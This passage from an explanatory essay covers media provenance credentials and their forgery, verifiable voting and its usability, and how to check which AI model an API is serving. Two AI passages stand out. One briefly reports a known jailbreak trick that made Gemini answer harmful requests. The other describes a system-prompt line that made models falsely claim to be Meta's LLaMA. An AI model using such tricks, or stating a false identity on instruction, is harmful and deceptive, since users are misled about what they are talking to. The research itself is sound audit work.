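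Even an unedited photograph can mislead. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) used a real picture of a meteor over a volcano in an experiment described below. People had shared the picture online, claiming that the meteor fell into the volcano, but it probably landed about 10 kilometres to the north. A flawless credential would have confirmed that nobody had altered the picture, and might have made the false caption more convincing.

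Apple promises that its feature will make it easy to verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". If someone points the phone at a screen, the sensor records whatever is on the screen. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), says that even when the provenance is valid, viewers must still decide how far to trust the signer.

### Why a missing credential proves nothing

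IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, has been scanning pictures on news websites for credentials. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* listed credentials in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen passed the check, one had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design service Canva two, and no camera maker had signed any.

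If those figures are typical of genuine pictures, and no fake picture has a credential, then a missing credential raises the odds that a picture is fake by about 0.2%. The comparable figure for a missing company name in a browser was 6%.

Authentic pictures can lose their credentials through everyday handling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file as causes. Goedecke, a technology blogger, notes that sending a picture as a Facebook message also removes its manifest. A manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, so keeping them would be expensive for a platform that stores billions of pictures.

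In guidance from January 2025, the US National Security Agency and its partners recommend a partial fix that the NSA calls Durable Content Credentials. These add an invisible watermark to the picture and a fingerprint, a summary that software can still match after small changes to the file. If the manifest is lost, software can use either one to look for a stored copy. Young and colleagues favour the watermark because they consider fingerprints too unreliable for a high-confidence result and costly to use on a large scale. Both methods work only if somebody stores the manifests and the viewer's software looks for them.

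A missing credential would be better evidence of a fake if nearly all authentic pictures had one. But then people who used old cameras or removed credentials for their own safety would come under suspicion.

### What the labels did to trust

Experiments on these labels seem to conflict. Feng and colleagues, who included staff from Adobe and the BBC, found that provenance information often lowered people's trust in pictures, but later researchers found that it raised trust in news sources and articles.

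Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain an imitation Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos, first without provenance information and then with it. Four of the nine came with a false claim, and two of those four were composites, made by combining several images. Participants rated their agreement with each claim from 1 to 5. The team already knew which claims were true, mostly from the fact-checking site Snopes, so it could measure whether people's judgement had improved:

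correction = |rating before − true rating| − |rating after − true rating|

The true rating of a false claim is 1. Someone whose rating of that claim moves from 4 to 2 therefore scores 3 − 1 = 2. A negative score means the person moved away from the truth.

Provenance worked well on the composites, for which the panel showed the original pictures. People moved between 0.82 and 0.92 points closer to the truth on average. With uncomposited pictures of everyday curiosities, agreement with the claims rose by 0.21 points, but people moved no closer to the truth on average. They must therefore have become more willing to believe false claims as well as true ones.

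About half of the participants saw a feed in which some credentials were labeled "incomplete", meaning the chain had a gap, or "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with it. The team did not explain these labels, because users of a real platform might get no explanation either. Agreement with an honest post's true claim fell by 1.24 points when the credential was invalid and by 0.45 points when it was incomplete.

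Everyone saw the plain feed first, so some of this change could have come from answering the same questions twice. But the team also compared people who saw the same genuine news photograph with different labels. Those who saw the "invalid" label moved 1.16 points further from the truth than those who saw a normal credential.

The label described the record, but many participants took it as a judgment of the picture. One suggested changing "incomplete credentials" to "something more condemning of the information". Yet participants rated their understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5. The team tried several icons and four names, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History", and found no significant difference between them.

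*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment, run in late 2024 with 6,114 people in Norway, Britain and the United States. Participants read previews of articles from two news sources in their own country, one that the public trusted highly and one it trusted less. The pictures had no label, a logo, a short label with the source and date, or a full panel that also described how the outlet had verified and edited the picture.

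On a seven-point scale, the logo raised trust in the news source by 0.13 points, the short label by 0.29 and the full panel by 0.50. The full panel also raised the perceived credibility of the images by 0.77 points. It had its largest effect, 2.01 points, on how clear people felt about things like who had made the picture and whether anyone had edited it.

Every picture in this experiment was a genuine stock or news photograph, so the experiment couldn't show whether labels help people tell real pictures from fakes. The researchers also had to make up some of the missing details and used the same placeholder text to describe the edits. That was a reasonable way to make the labels comparable, but people's trust therefore rose partly in response to invented information. The labels helped the less trusted outlets slightly more. Trattner and colleagues see this as an opportunity for such outlets,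 but by O'Neill's standard it is an improvement only if the outlets deserve the extra trust.

They also describe an earlier BBC study by Monday and Strappelli, in which labels increased trust among 83% of participants and 96% found the labels useful. That study covered only BBC News and was not peer-reviewed. Neither percentage shows whether people understood the label. Some of the BBC's early research suggested that too much detail might be counterproductive, but the most detailed label did best in the larger experiment.

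Only one of these teams, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, tested whether people knew what the label meant. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, they gave 202 people a simulated news site with a C2PA label, no label, or an "Image Trust Score" modelled on the letter grades that some European countries put on food. The grades ran from A to E, but participants saw only A. All the labels raised trust in the articles, but none significantly raised trust in the images they described. With about 50 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

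When asked what the label represented, 44% of participants who had seen one wrongly chose "How trustworthy the article is". The true level of misunderstanding was probably higher, because the researchers accepted "How trustworthy the image is" and "How much of the picture is real/fake" as correct, although a C2PA record establishes neither. Only 4% of those with the C2PA label clicked for an explanation. Participants found the letter grade easier to understand, perhaps because it looked like the verdict they wanted.

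| Study | Trust | Accuracy | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Fell for most false or faulty items | Better for composites, worse for honest items with faulty credentials | Self-rated only |
| BBC, as described by Trattner and colleagues | Rose for 83% of people | Not reported | Not reported |
| Trattner and colleagues | Rose for news sources | Not tested | Self-rated only |
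| Forstner and colleagues | Rose for articles, not clearly for images | Not tested | Tested; 44% thought the label rated the article |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the labels gave participants different information. Feng and colleagues' participants learned that some pictures were composites or had faulty records, so their trust fell. The two later experiments showed only favourable labels on genuine pictures.

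The fairest comparison is with the honest posts in Feng and colleagues' feeds where every credential looked normal. Trust in those posts rose by only 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant. Feng and colleagues' participants had to click an icon to see the details, and most posts came from invented strangers. Trattner and colleagues put the details below the picture and used real news brands. They acknowledge that the prominent display probably amplified the effect. Readers on a real website might not notice the label.

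### Nikon signs a flying pug

None of these experiments included a forged credential, but forgeries were already possible. On August 27, 2025, Nikon released an update that added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera, saying it wanted to protect people and companies in the imaging industry from falsified pictures. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw that made the camera sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he then got the Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

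Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. In the week before September 22, it emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. The email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, said that the credentials on existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their credentials too, because nobody could tell their pictures from forgeries by the signature.

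Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. But a camera could keep signing pictures if its owner did not connect it to Nikon's online service, and the usual checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless someone changed a setting. The pug picture failed the check only when Horshack turned that setting on.

### A security analysis of the standard

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that this was a weakness of the whole system. The team, which included a National Security Agency researcher, studied the C2PA specifications, the programs that check credentials and the scheme that certifies those programs. It also modeled the protocol mathematically to look for cases in which the signer and the checker could believe different things.

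Months after Nikon's announcement, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on an AI image from Horshack's camera as valid, while another approved tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither displayed the fact that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, but Horshack's test shows it had taken effect by September 22.

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because when software asks an online service about a certificate, the service can learn something about what the user is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that the standard forbids a more private method, the downloadable lists of revoked certificates that Cooper describes for websites.

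The team found several other problems.

- An attacker can replace the timestamp on a signed picture, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location outside the protected part of the file, which lets people remove it later for privacy. The team changed the location in one picture, and a checking tool displayed the false one without a warning.
- A picture from an Arizona election office passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.
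- C2PA certifies products largely on the basis of what their makers report, without examining the code.

If the camera's signature didn't cover the location, a forger could change the recorded location of the newspaper's flood image to another city and the signature would remain valid.

Only some of these findings contradict C2PA's claims. According to the team, C2PA promises in its specifications only that a checking tool will detect tampering with the credential and with the protected parts of the file. The team added three goals that it considers essential, including protection of the whole file and agreement between tools. The changed location violates one of the added goals. Accepting a revoked certificate is worse because it lets someone with a stolen key forge a complete credential, which also breaks the original promises.

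According to Goedecke, Krawetz was already a leading critic of C2PA, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation. Horshack's tests provide it on revocation. The team concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures.

The team reports that Google adopted some of its suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and that C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of the specification in January 2026. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining concerns. According to Young and colleagues, version 2.3 also lets a signing certificate indicate how secure the device is, so an app could treat a well-protected phone differently from an ordinary camera.

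A high security rating has not prevented forgery. Google's Pixel Camera app has the highest rating that C2PA currently defines, yet *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image that passed as an unedited Pixel photograph and a forged video that YouTube labelled "captured with a camera". Google appears to have removed the label the same day. In October, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an image of winning lottery numbers whose credential dated it to several hours before the draw.

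### Making real pictures look fake

Attackers can also use credentials to discredit genuine pictures. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for making authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a minister accepting an envelope of cash. An ally of the minister opens the picture in an AI editing program, changes a few leaves in the background and posts the new version. The program records that someone used AI and signs the record. If a social media site shortens this to "Edited with AI", many viewers may conclude that the envelope is fake. Every signature is valid and every statement is true, so a stricter cryptographic check would not help.

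Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show where a picture was edited and, if possible, display small copies of the original images. In this case, viewers could see that only the leaves had changed. They would still have to open the details, which few people did in Forstner and colleagues' experiment.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how an attacker can strip the manifest from a file and attach a new one with different statements. If the attacker has a certificate, the new signature is valid. The main sign of the forgery may be an unfamiliar signer, and experience with company names in browsers suggests that few people will notice it.

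Microsoft helped to found C2PA, so it has little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses. Young and colleagues advise the makers of checking tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results. These come from a valid manifest created and signed in a secure environment, or from a watermark that leads back to such a manifest. Forensic investigators could have access to weaker evidence, such as fingerprint matches. If a tool shows weaker results to the public, it should clearly distinguish them from high-confidence ones.

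Feng and colleagues' results support this advice. People who saw the words "incomplete" and "invalid" became less accurate at judging honest pictures, so a tool that withheld uncertain results would spare them some mistakes. But withholding evidence could hurt honest photographers. Young and colleagues say a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence results without special security hardware. They suggest that tools still display valid credentials from such cameras but discourage people from relying on them too much. How to do that is an open question, and they call for research on how people interpret the display.

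### Official trials and labelling laws

On October 6, 2026, the British government announced a trial of credentials on some of its digital content. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* promises that anyone, including reporters and fact-checkers, will be able to confirm that a file is the government's and that nobody has altered it misleadingly. A credential can list edits, but it can't determine whether they are misleading.

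People have to open the file on a separate website to see the credential. The government suggests Adobe's Inspect tool, which Golaszewski and colleagues found accepting a signature from a revoked certificate. Someone who receives a fake government video on their phone will see nothing unusual, since most real videos have no visible credential either. The trial may be more useful to journalists, who have a reason to check and may know how to interpret the result.

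European and American lawmakers have concentrated on labelling AI output. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did so. These rules began to apply in August 2026. That month Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, reported that they had forced Anthropic to watermark AI-generated text. Masnick objects that a simple label for AI use does not distinguish people with good reasons to use these tools, such as non-native English speakers, from people who use them to deceive.

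California's AI Transparency Act also requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting them. A 2025 amendment set the starting date at August 2, 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users whether a file contains provenance data and may not knowingly remove it. From 2028, camera makers must let buyers choose to add it. The platform rule could help the newspaper's flood picture more than any improvement to the label, because the label can't appear if the upload has removed the manifest.

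Marking AI output will not stop a forger who uses software that ignores these laws. It may make unmarked fakes more convincing if people come to expect a label on everything that AI produces.

Laws that preserve credentials can also endanger the people who film. Masnick describes a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary maker enters her name, email address and country while installing editing software that supports C2PA. She later wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the credential might identify her even though she never used AI. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules but warns that poorly designed systems could be used for surveillance. A person in her position has good reason to remove the credential before sending the file, so some of the most important genuine footage may reach the public without one.

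## Voting machines and the right to check without expert knowledge

In the cases so far, people who couldn't check an attestation had to rely on someone who could, such as a browser maker or a security company. In 2009 Germany's highest court ruled that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election themselves. Cryptographic voting may not be able to meet this requirement, which doesn't apply to browser makers or camera makers.

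### Two million votes inside a machine

In the 2005 German parliamentary election, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment (2009), voters pressed keys on a panel that looked like the ballot paper, and a small display let them review their choices. The machine stored the votes only on a removable memory module. When voting closed, it counted them and could print the totals.

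Voters liked the machines and found them easy to use, and towns needed fewer polling stations and staff, according to *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, published by NDI, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad. But two voters challenged the election, though they had no proof that anyone had tampered with a machine. One of them argued that the machines had made such proof impossible to get.

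Each machine could display two checksums as a kind of attestation. Officials could compare these short codes, calculated from the machine's software, with the manufacturer's declaration. But the machine's own software calculated them, so a manipulated program could have displayed the expected codes. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that in tests on a similar Nedap model, someone with a little technical knowledge and brief training could swap a storage component in under five minutes.

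### Why official approval was not enough

The Interior Ministry replied that experts had already checked the machines. A federal technical institute had examined a sample of each type, the ministry had approved it, and the manufacturer had declared that the machines it delivered were identical to the sample. The ministry refused to publish the test reports because they contained Nedap's trade secrets. It argued that official testing replaced public monitoring of what happened inside the machine, and that the public could still watch who voted and see the printed result.

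The court disagreed. It reasoned that in a parliamentary democracy the state gets its authority from elections, so the state's own assurance that an election was sound cannot be enough. Citizens need "well-founded trust", which depends on being able to check the election. O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness leads to much the same conclusion and explains why the machines' popularity did not settle the case.

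The court derived two requirements from this. Voters must be able to verify, without detailed knowledge of computers, that the machine has recorded their vote accurately, at least as a basis for a later recount. Citizens must also be able to check how officials arrive at the result.

Nedap's machines met neither requirement. The display showed voters that the machine had registered a vote, but not what it had stored. Comparing the number of voters with the number of votes would reveal a missing vote, but not one that the software had moved to another party. Officials could read the memory module a second time, but if the machine had stored the wrong votes, the recount would repeat the error.

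The court held that official tests could not make up for voters' inability to check the count themselves, because the tests take place long before anyone votes and only specialists can evaluate them. Publishing the test reports or even the source code would not make up for it either. The court was stricter with computers than with paper because falsifying a paper election takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas a change to one program can affect every machine that runs it.

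The court allowed exceptions such as postal voting, which is harder for the public to monitor but lets more people take part. It found no comparable justification for the machines. A fast result was not a constitutional interest, and officials usually had a provisional result within hours without them.

The 2005 result stood because nothing suggested that the machines had malfunctioned. *Voting machines* (2022), a page by Germany's federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin), notes that the judgment does not ban voting computers. The court said that a machine could be acceptable if it also printed a paper record for the voter to check and officials kept that record for a recount. It expressly left open whether other technical solutions might comply. According to NDI, Germany made no further moves to adopt compliant machines.

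### How to count votes that nobody can read

Cryptographers have been working on end-to-end verifiable voting since the 1980s. It is meant to let voters check that the system recorded their vote correctly, and let anyone check the count, without revealing how any individual voted. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) explains the idea to election officials and policymakers.

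Helios, a web-based system that several universities have used, works roughly as follows.

1. The voter's computer encrypts the vote and displays a tracker, which is a hash of the encrypted ballot.
2. The voter logs in and casts the ballot. Helios adds it, still encrypted, to a public list, where the voter can look for the tracker.
3. Anyone can combine the encrypted ballots on the list into one encrypted total.
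4. Trustees, who each hold part of the secret key, decrypt the total together and publish a proof that they did so correctly.

The third step relies on a type of encryption that allows addition without decryption. Let E(v) stand for an encrypted vote, where v is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

E(v₁) × E(v₂) × … × E(vₙ) = E(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Multiplying encrypted votes of 1, 0 and 1 gives an encrypted 2. The trustees decrypt only this total, so nobody has to decrypt any individual ballot. Each encryption also includes a fresh random number, so two encrypted yes votes look different. To stop a cheat from submitting a vote worth 1,000, each ballot comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it contains either 0 or 1.

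A voter can look for a tracker on a list without knowing any mathematics, and can complain if the ballot is missing or different. But the tracker is a meaningless string of characters, and someone has to run software that checks the proofs to be sure that the trustees added up the ballots correctly.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

Even experts can get the fourth step wrong. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, elects its board with Helios. In its 2022 election, members cast 645 votes and the association published the data for checking the result (IACR, 2022).

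In the IACR's 2025 election, three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption required all three parts. One trustee permanently lost theirs, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (IACR, 2025). On November 21 the association announced that it could not decrypt the result and was voiding the election. A second vote ran from that day to December 20. The IACR's *Board of Directors* page lists officers whose terms began in 2026, so the second vote evidently produced a result.

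The committee pointed out that anyone could confirm the problem on the election's public page, where two trustees had uploaded their parts of the decryption and one had not. But the page could not show whether the third trustee had lost the key or was refusing to use it, so members had to rely on the committee's explanation.

The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could secretly read people's votes. After the failure it announced that any two parts would be enough in future. If each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing their part, the chance of a failed election is

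- three parts needed: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%
- two parts needed: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The new rule makes failure about a hundred times less likely, but two dishonest trustees can now break ballot secrecy, and no proof on the public list would reveal it.

### Making the machine open a ballot

A correct count does not help if the voter's computer encrypted the wrong vote. For example, a voter might choose the Green candidate while malicious software encrypts a vote for Blue. The tracker would still appear on the list and every proof would still be valid. Benaloh described this as perhaps the last big obstacle to verifiable elections in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing* (2007).

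His solution, now known as the Benaloh challenge, lets voters test the machine.

1. The voter makes a choice, and the machine encrypts it and displays or prints the tracker. From this point it can't change the encrypted ballot without changing the tracker.
2. The voter decides whether to cast the ballot or challenge it.
3. If the voter challenges it, the machine has to reveal the vote and the random number it used. A second device can then repeat the encryption and compare the result with the tracker.
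4. The voter throws the opened ballot away and starts again.

The opened ballot can't count, because the voter could use it to prove to a vote buyer or a threatening employer how they had voted. The test works because the machine has to produce the tracker before the voter indicates whether they will challenge it. If the machine encrypts Blue for a Green voter who then challenges, it must either show that it encrypted Blue or reveal a random number that doesn't match the tracker.

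Benaloh argued that testing every ballot might be neither practical nor necessary. If voters test 1% of ballots at random, a machine that alters k ballots gets caught at least once with probability

P(caught) = 1 − 0.99^k

The chance of catching the attacker is about 63% if 100 ballots are altered and more than 99% if 500 are, whatever the size of the electorate. A few people who test can therefore protect everyone else, and a political party could ask some of its supporters to do it. Small contests are less safe, because an attacker may need to alter fewer votes. If 20 are enough to decide a village election, the chance of catching the attacker is only 18%.

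These figures assume that the machine can't predict which voters will test it. If blind voters using the audio interface never challenged a ballot, for example, the machine could alter only their votes without a challenge exposing it.

In Estonia, people who vote online can use a phone app to see which vote the election server received. Only a few percent do so, but if 4% check at random, there is about a 98% chance of discovering that 100 votes were altered. Unlike the Benaloh challenge, the app checks a vote that the person has cast, which could help them sell it. Estonia therefore lets people vote again later and counts only the last online vote. *How to Challenge and Cast Your e-Vote* (2016) also addresses this problem, proposing a way to check the encrypted vote before casting it, with safeguards against coercion. Moser, Mueller and colleagues (2024) conclude that no single method of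 checking the voter's device suits every election.

All these calculations also assume that officials believe voters who complain. If the machine reveals a random number that doesn't match the tracker, an expert can demonstrate the fault to anyone, provided the tracker can be shown to have come from that machine. But the machine could also encrypt a vote for Blue and then reveal the correct random number, which would confirm that the ballot was for Blue. If the voter insists on having chosen Green, officials can't tell whether the machine changed the vote or the voter pressed the wrong key.

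If voters test 1,000 of the 100,000 ballots in an election, and one tester in 1,000 makes a mistake or lies, officials would get about one false complaint even if every machine worked correctly. An attacker who altered 100 ballots would add one real complaint on average, and two complaints would hardly justify a new election. Altering 500 would add about five, which would be much harder to put down to chance. Testing 1% of ballots therefore gives a 63% chance that someone catches the smaller attack, but a much lower chance that anyone acts on it.

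### Whether voters manage the steps

The calculations also depend on people being able to use these systems. Benaloh (2006), in *Simple Verifiable Elections*, acknowledged that complexity had held back their adoption. In its research review, *Innovation for accessible and secure voting* (2024), the Center for Civic Design observes that early projects focused on the technology rather than the voter's experience.

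In *Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems* (2014), Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues asked 37 people in Houston to vote with Helios and two paper-based systems, Prêt à Voter and Scantegrity II. Only 58% of the attempts produced a cast ballot. Some people who had failed thought they had succeeded, so in a real election they would not have asked for help. In *From Error to Error*, Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues traced most of the Helios failures to people who did not log in. These people may have thought they were finished once they had encrypted the ballot, but Helios required them to log in before casting it.

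Participants did no better at checking, and 53% of the time they failed to verify that the system had counted their ballot, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that they would have to. With Scantegrity II, voters use a special pen that reveals a code beside each choice, and they copy the codes to compare with a website later. Only one of the nine people who tried to copy all 27 codes got them all right. Someone who miscopies a code may think the system has changed their vote and report a fraud that never happened. The experiment did not include the Benaloh challenge, in which voters have to do even more.

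*Scantegrity Responds to Rice Study on Usability*, by Scantegrity's developers McBurnett, Carback and colleagues, argued that the study lacked an appropriate control system. Acemyan and colleagues had compared their results with earlier experiments in their laboratory, in which everyone managed to cast a ballot with many of the older methods. The developers had a stake in the outcome, but their criticism is fair. Without a conventional system in the same experiment, it is hard to say how much of the trouble came from the verification steps and how much from the instructions or equipment. Acemyan and colleagues had also built their own imitations of the two paper systems.

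It doesn't account for the people who thought they had voted but hadn't. Still, the failures don't seem inevitable. The same group later tested STAR-Vote, another cryptographic system, and reported that it was easy to use (Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, 2022, *Summative Usability Assessments of STAR-Vote*).

### Whether voters check a printout

The German court suggested a paper record that the voter can read, which sounds much easier to check. Many American polling places have ballot-marking devices, which let voters choose candidates on a touchscreen and then print a paper ballot for a scanner to count. If someone tampers with the scanner, officials can find out by auditing the paper. But if the ballot-marking device prints the wrong name, the paper itself is wrong. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* that an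 audit can't detect this, so security depends on voters noticing.

Researchers held a mock election in Michigan with machines they had altered to print mistakes. According to the University of Michigan's *Voters fail mock election, exposing voting machine flaws* (2020), only 40% of participants checked their printout without a prompt, and only 6.6% discovered the error. A sign above the scanner telling people to check was not effective, but MIT Technology Review's *New secure voting machines are still vulnerable* reports that more people reviewed their ballots and reported errors when given spoken instructions.

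DeMillo, Kadel and Marks watched voters in a real polling place and found that half did not look at their printout at all. The other half looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests. These results, described in Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, are no more encouraging than those from a mock election, where people might take less care because nothing is at stake.

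People can spot errors if they have to look. Kortum (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required participants to compare their printout with the list of candidates they had used to vote. They made only four mistakes in 1,440 contests. This doesn't contradict the Michigan result, because that experiment measured what people do when nobody makes them check.

Even a detection rate of 6.6% would expose an attack if officials took complaints seriously. In an election with 100,000 ballots and a lead of one percentage point, an attacker would have to switch about 500 votes to produce a tie. About 33 voters would notice. Each could ask for a new ballot and correct their vote, but poll workers might assume that they had touched the wrong name on the screen. The other 467 ballots would go into the box with the wrong vote, and a recount would count the same wrong votes again.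 If officials did recognise the attack, they still couldn't work out from the paper ballots who had won, and might have to hold the election again.

A printout satisfies the German court's demand that voters be able to check, but the court did not ask how many would. That is a reasonable way to define a right, though whether the right protects the election depends on how many voters use it and how officials respond to their complaints.

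### Two readings of the judgment

The court's rule could count against end-to-end verifiable voting or allow it, depending on what it means for citizens to check something themselves.

On the strict reading, cryptographic voting does not meet the court's standard. The court said that voters must not have to rely on a system they cannot personally inspect. A voter can find a tracker on a list, but cannot know why its presence shows that the vote went to the right candidate without understanding the mathematics. Publishing source code did not satisfy the court because only specialists could evaluate it, and even fewer people can evaluate a zero-knowledge proof. The Chaos Computer Club had warned the judges that better technical security makes a system more complex, so fewer people can examine it.

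On the more generous reading, any citizen need only be able to choose an expert to do the checking. This is delegated verification, but it differs from official approval in ways that mattered to the court. In the Nedap case, the institute tested a sample before the election, and the ministry kept the institute's reports secret. The data from a verifiable election cover the actual count, and anyone can examine them afterwards without the government's permission. A citizen who distrusts one expert can go to another, or to an opposition party. Paper elections also involve delegation, since nobody can watch every polling station and most people leave the counting to strangers. The court also said that other technical solutions might be possible.

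The strict reading fits the judgment better. The court wrote that a citizen must be able to verify the election "himself or herself", and hiring a mathematician would not easily meet that requirement. Any citizen can count a pile of paper ballots if two observers disagree about it, but a citizen faced with two cryptographers who disagree about a proof is like Goldman's novice and has to judge the experts instead of the evidence. The generous reading is right that a verifiable election gives citizens far more than a certificate from a ministry, and a future court could decide that this is enough.

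Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by combining paper ballots with cryptographic checks, as Scantegrity II already does. Voters mark paper ballots, which a scanner reads and officials keep, so people without training could recount them by hand. The codes also let voters look up their ballots from home, a check that paper alone doesn't offer. Under the court's rule, the paper would have to be sufficient by itself, and the cryptography would be an optional extra.

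Such a system also makes unnoticed printout errors less of a problem, because people who mark a ballot by hand don't have to check whether a machine printed what they chose. But disabled voters who can't mark paper without a machine would still have to check its output, and a blind voter would need a second device to read it aloud.

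## Proving which AI model is answering

People who use an AI system, like the German voters who used Nedap's machines, can see what appears on the screen but not the software that produced it. Suppose a clinic pays for an AI model to draft replies to patients, and chose that model because it did well in an independent test of medical knowledge. The clinic wants to know whether the model now answering is the one it pays for, and whether that model is the one that was tested.

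The clinic usually reaches the model through an API, which lets its software send questions to another company's computers. The connection's certificate proves which company's domain the software has reached, but an ordinary answer includes no proof of which model wrote it.

### Models sold under another name

Large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The provider can use a smaller model or a compressed copy of the advertised one, or send only some requests to the substitute. A provider may also switch models for a more innocent reason, such as redirecting requests when the advertised model is overloaded.

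The risk is greater with unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often at a discount or in countries where the developers do not offer them. They found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers. Fifteen of the 17 had individual operators who did not clearly disclose their identity.

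Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers, using a program that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model. At two resellers, for example, "GPT-5" answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. In tests on models the researchers ran themselves, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutes, so errors of that size would not explain 11 mismatches. But four of the 11 pointed to a newer or larger model from the same developer, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to substitute. The researchers say their results do not establish what the resellers intended.

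The most worrying result for the clinic is that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers despite scoring far lower there on MedQA, a set of questions based on US medical licensing exams. It answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each reseller. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points lower on competition mathematics at one reseller, although two kinds of identity test detected no problem.

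Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause. The resellers may have run the right model with settings that made its answers worse, perhaps by cutting its reasoning short, or they may have substituted another model without the tests detecting it. In either case, a clinic that had confirmed the model's name would still have been using a service that got most medical questions wrong.

Resellers can distort safety research too. When the team used a known trick to get Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer harmful requests, its answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher who tested only a reseller's version would have underestimated the risk from Google's.

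### Judging a model by its answers

The simplest check is to ask the chatbot which model it is. This has the same weakness as the checksums on Nedap's machines, which the machines' own software calculated. Cai and colleagues added a line to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a provider puts before the user's question, identifying models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba as Meta's LLaMA. The models usually repeated this claim. Without that line, models could generally name their model family, but direct questions about details such as their size got reliable answers less than 5% of the time.

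Test scores are harder to fake, but they don't always reveal a substitution. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" behaved more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two real models on difficult science questions, Qwen scored 42.9% and GPT-4o-mini 44.6%, so an auditor using only those questions would probably not have suspected a substitution. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

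Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a more sensitive method that compares the wording of answers instead of their correctness. An auditor puts the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, several times each because models vary their answers. The auditor then calculates

distance = S(genuine, genuine) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(genuine, service)

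where S is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). Suppose answers are 50 tokens long and two answers from the genuine model match at 20 positions on average. If the service runs the same model, every kind of pair matches at about 20 positions and the distance is close to zero. If answers from the service match one another at 20 positions but match the genuine ones at only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12.

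To see whether chance could produce a distance of 12, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the two sets of answers together and recalculate the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor flags the service.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been compressed or watermarked by Gao and colleagues. In summer 2024, the researchers tried it on 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. It flagged 11, whereas chance alone would account for one or two. Some differed more from Meta's original than an entirely different model would have.

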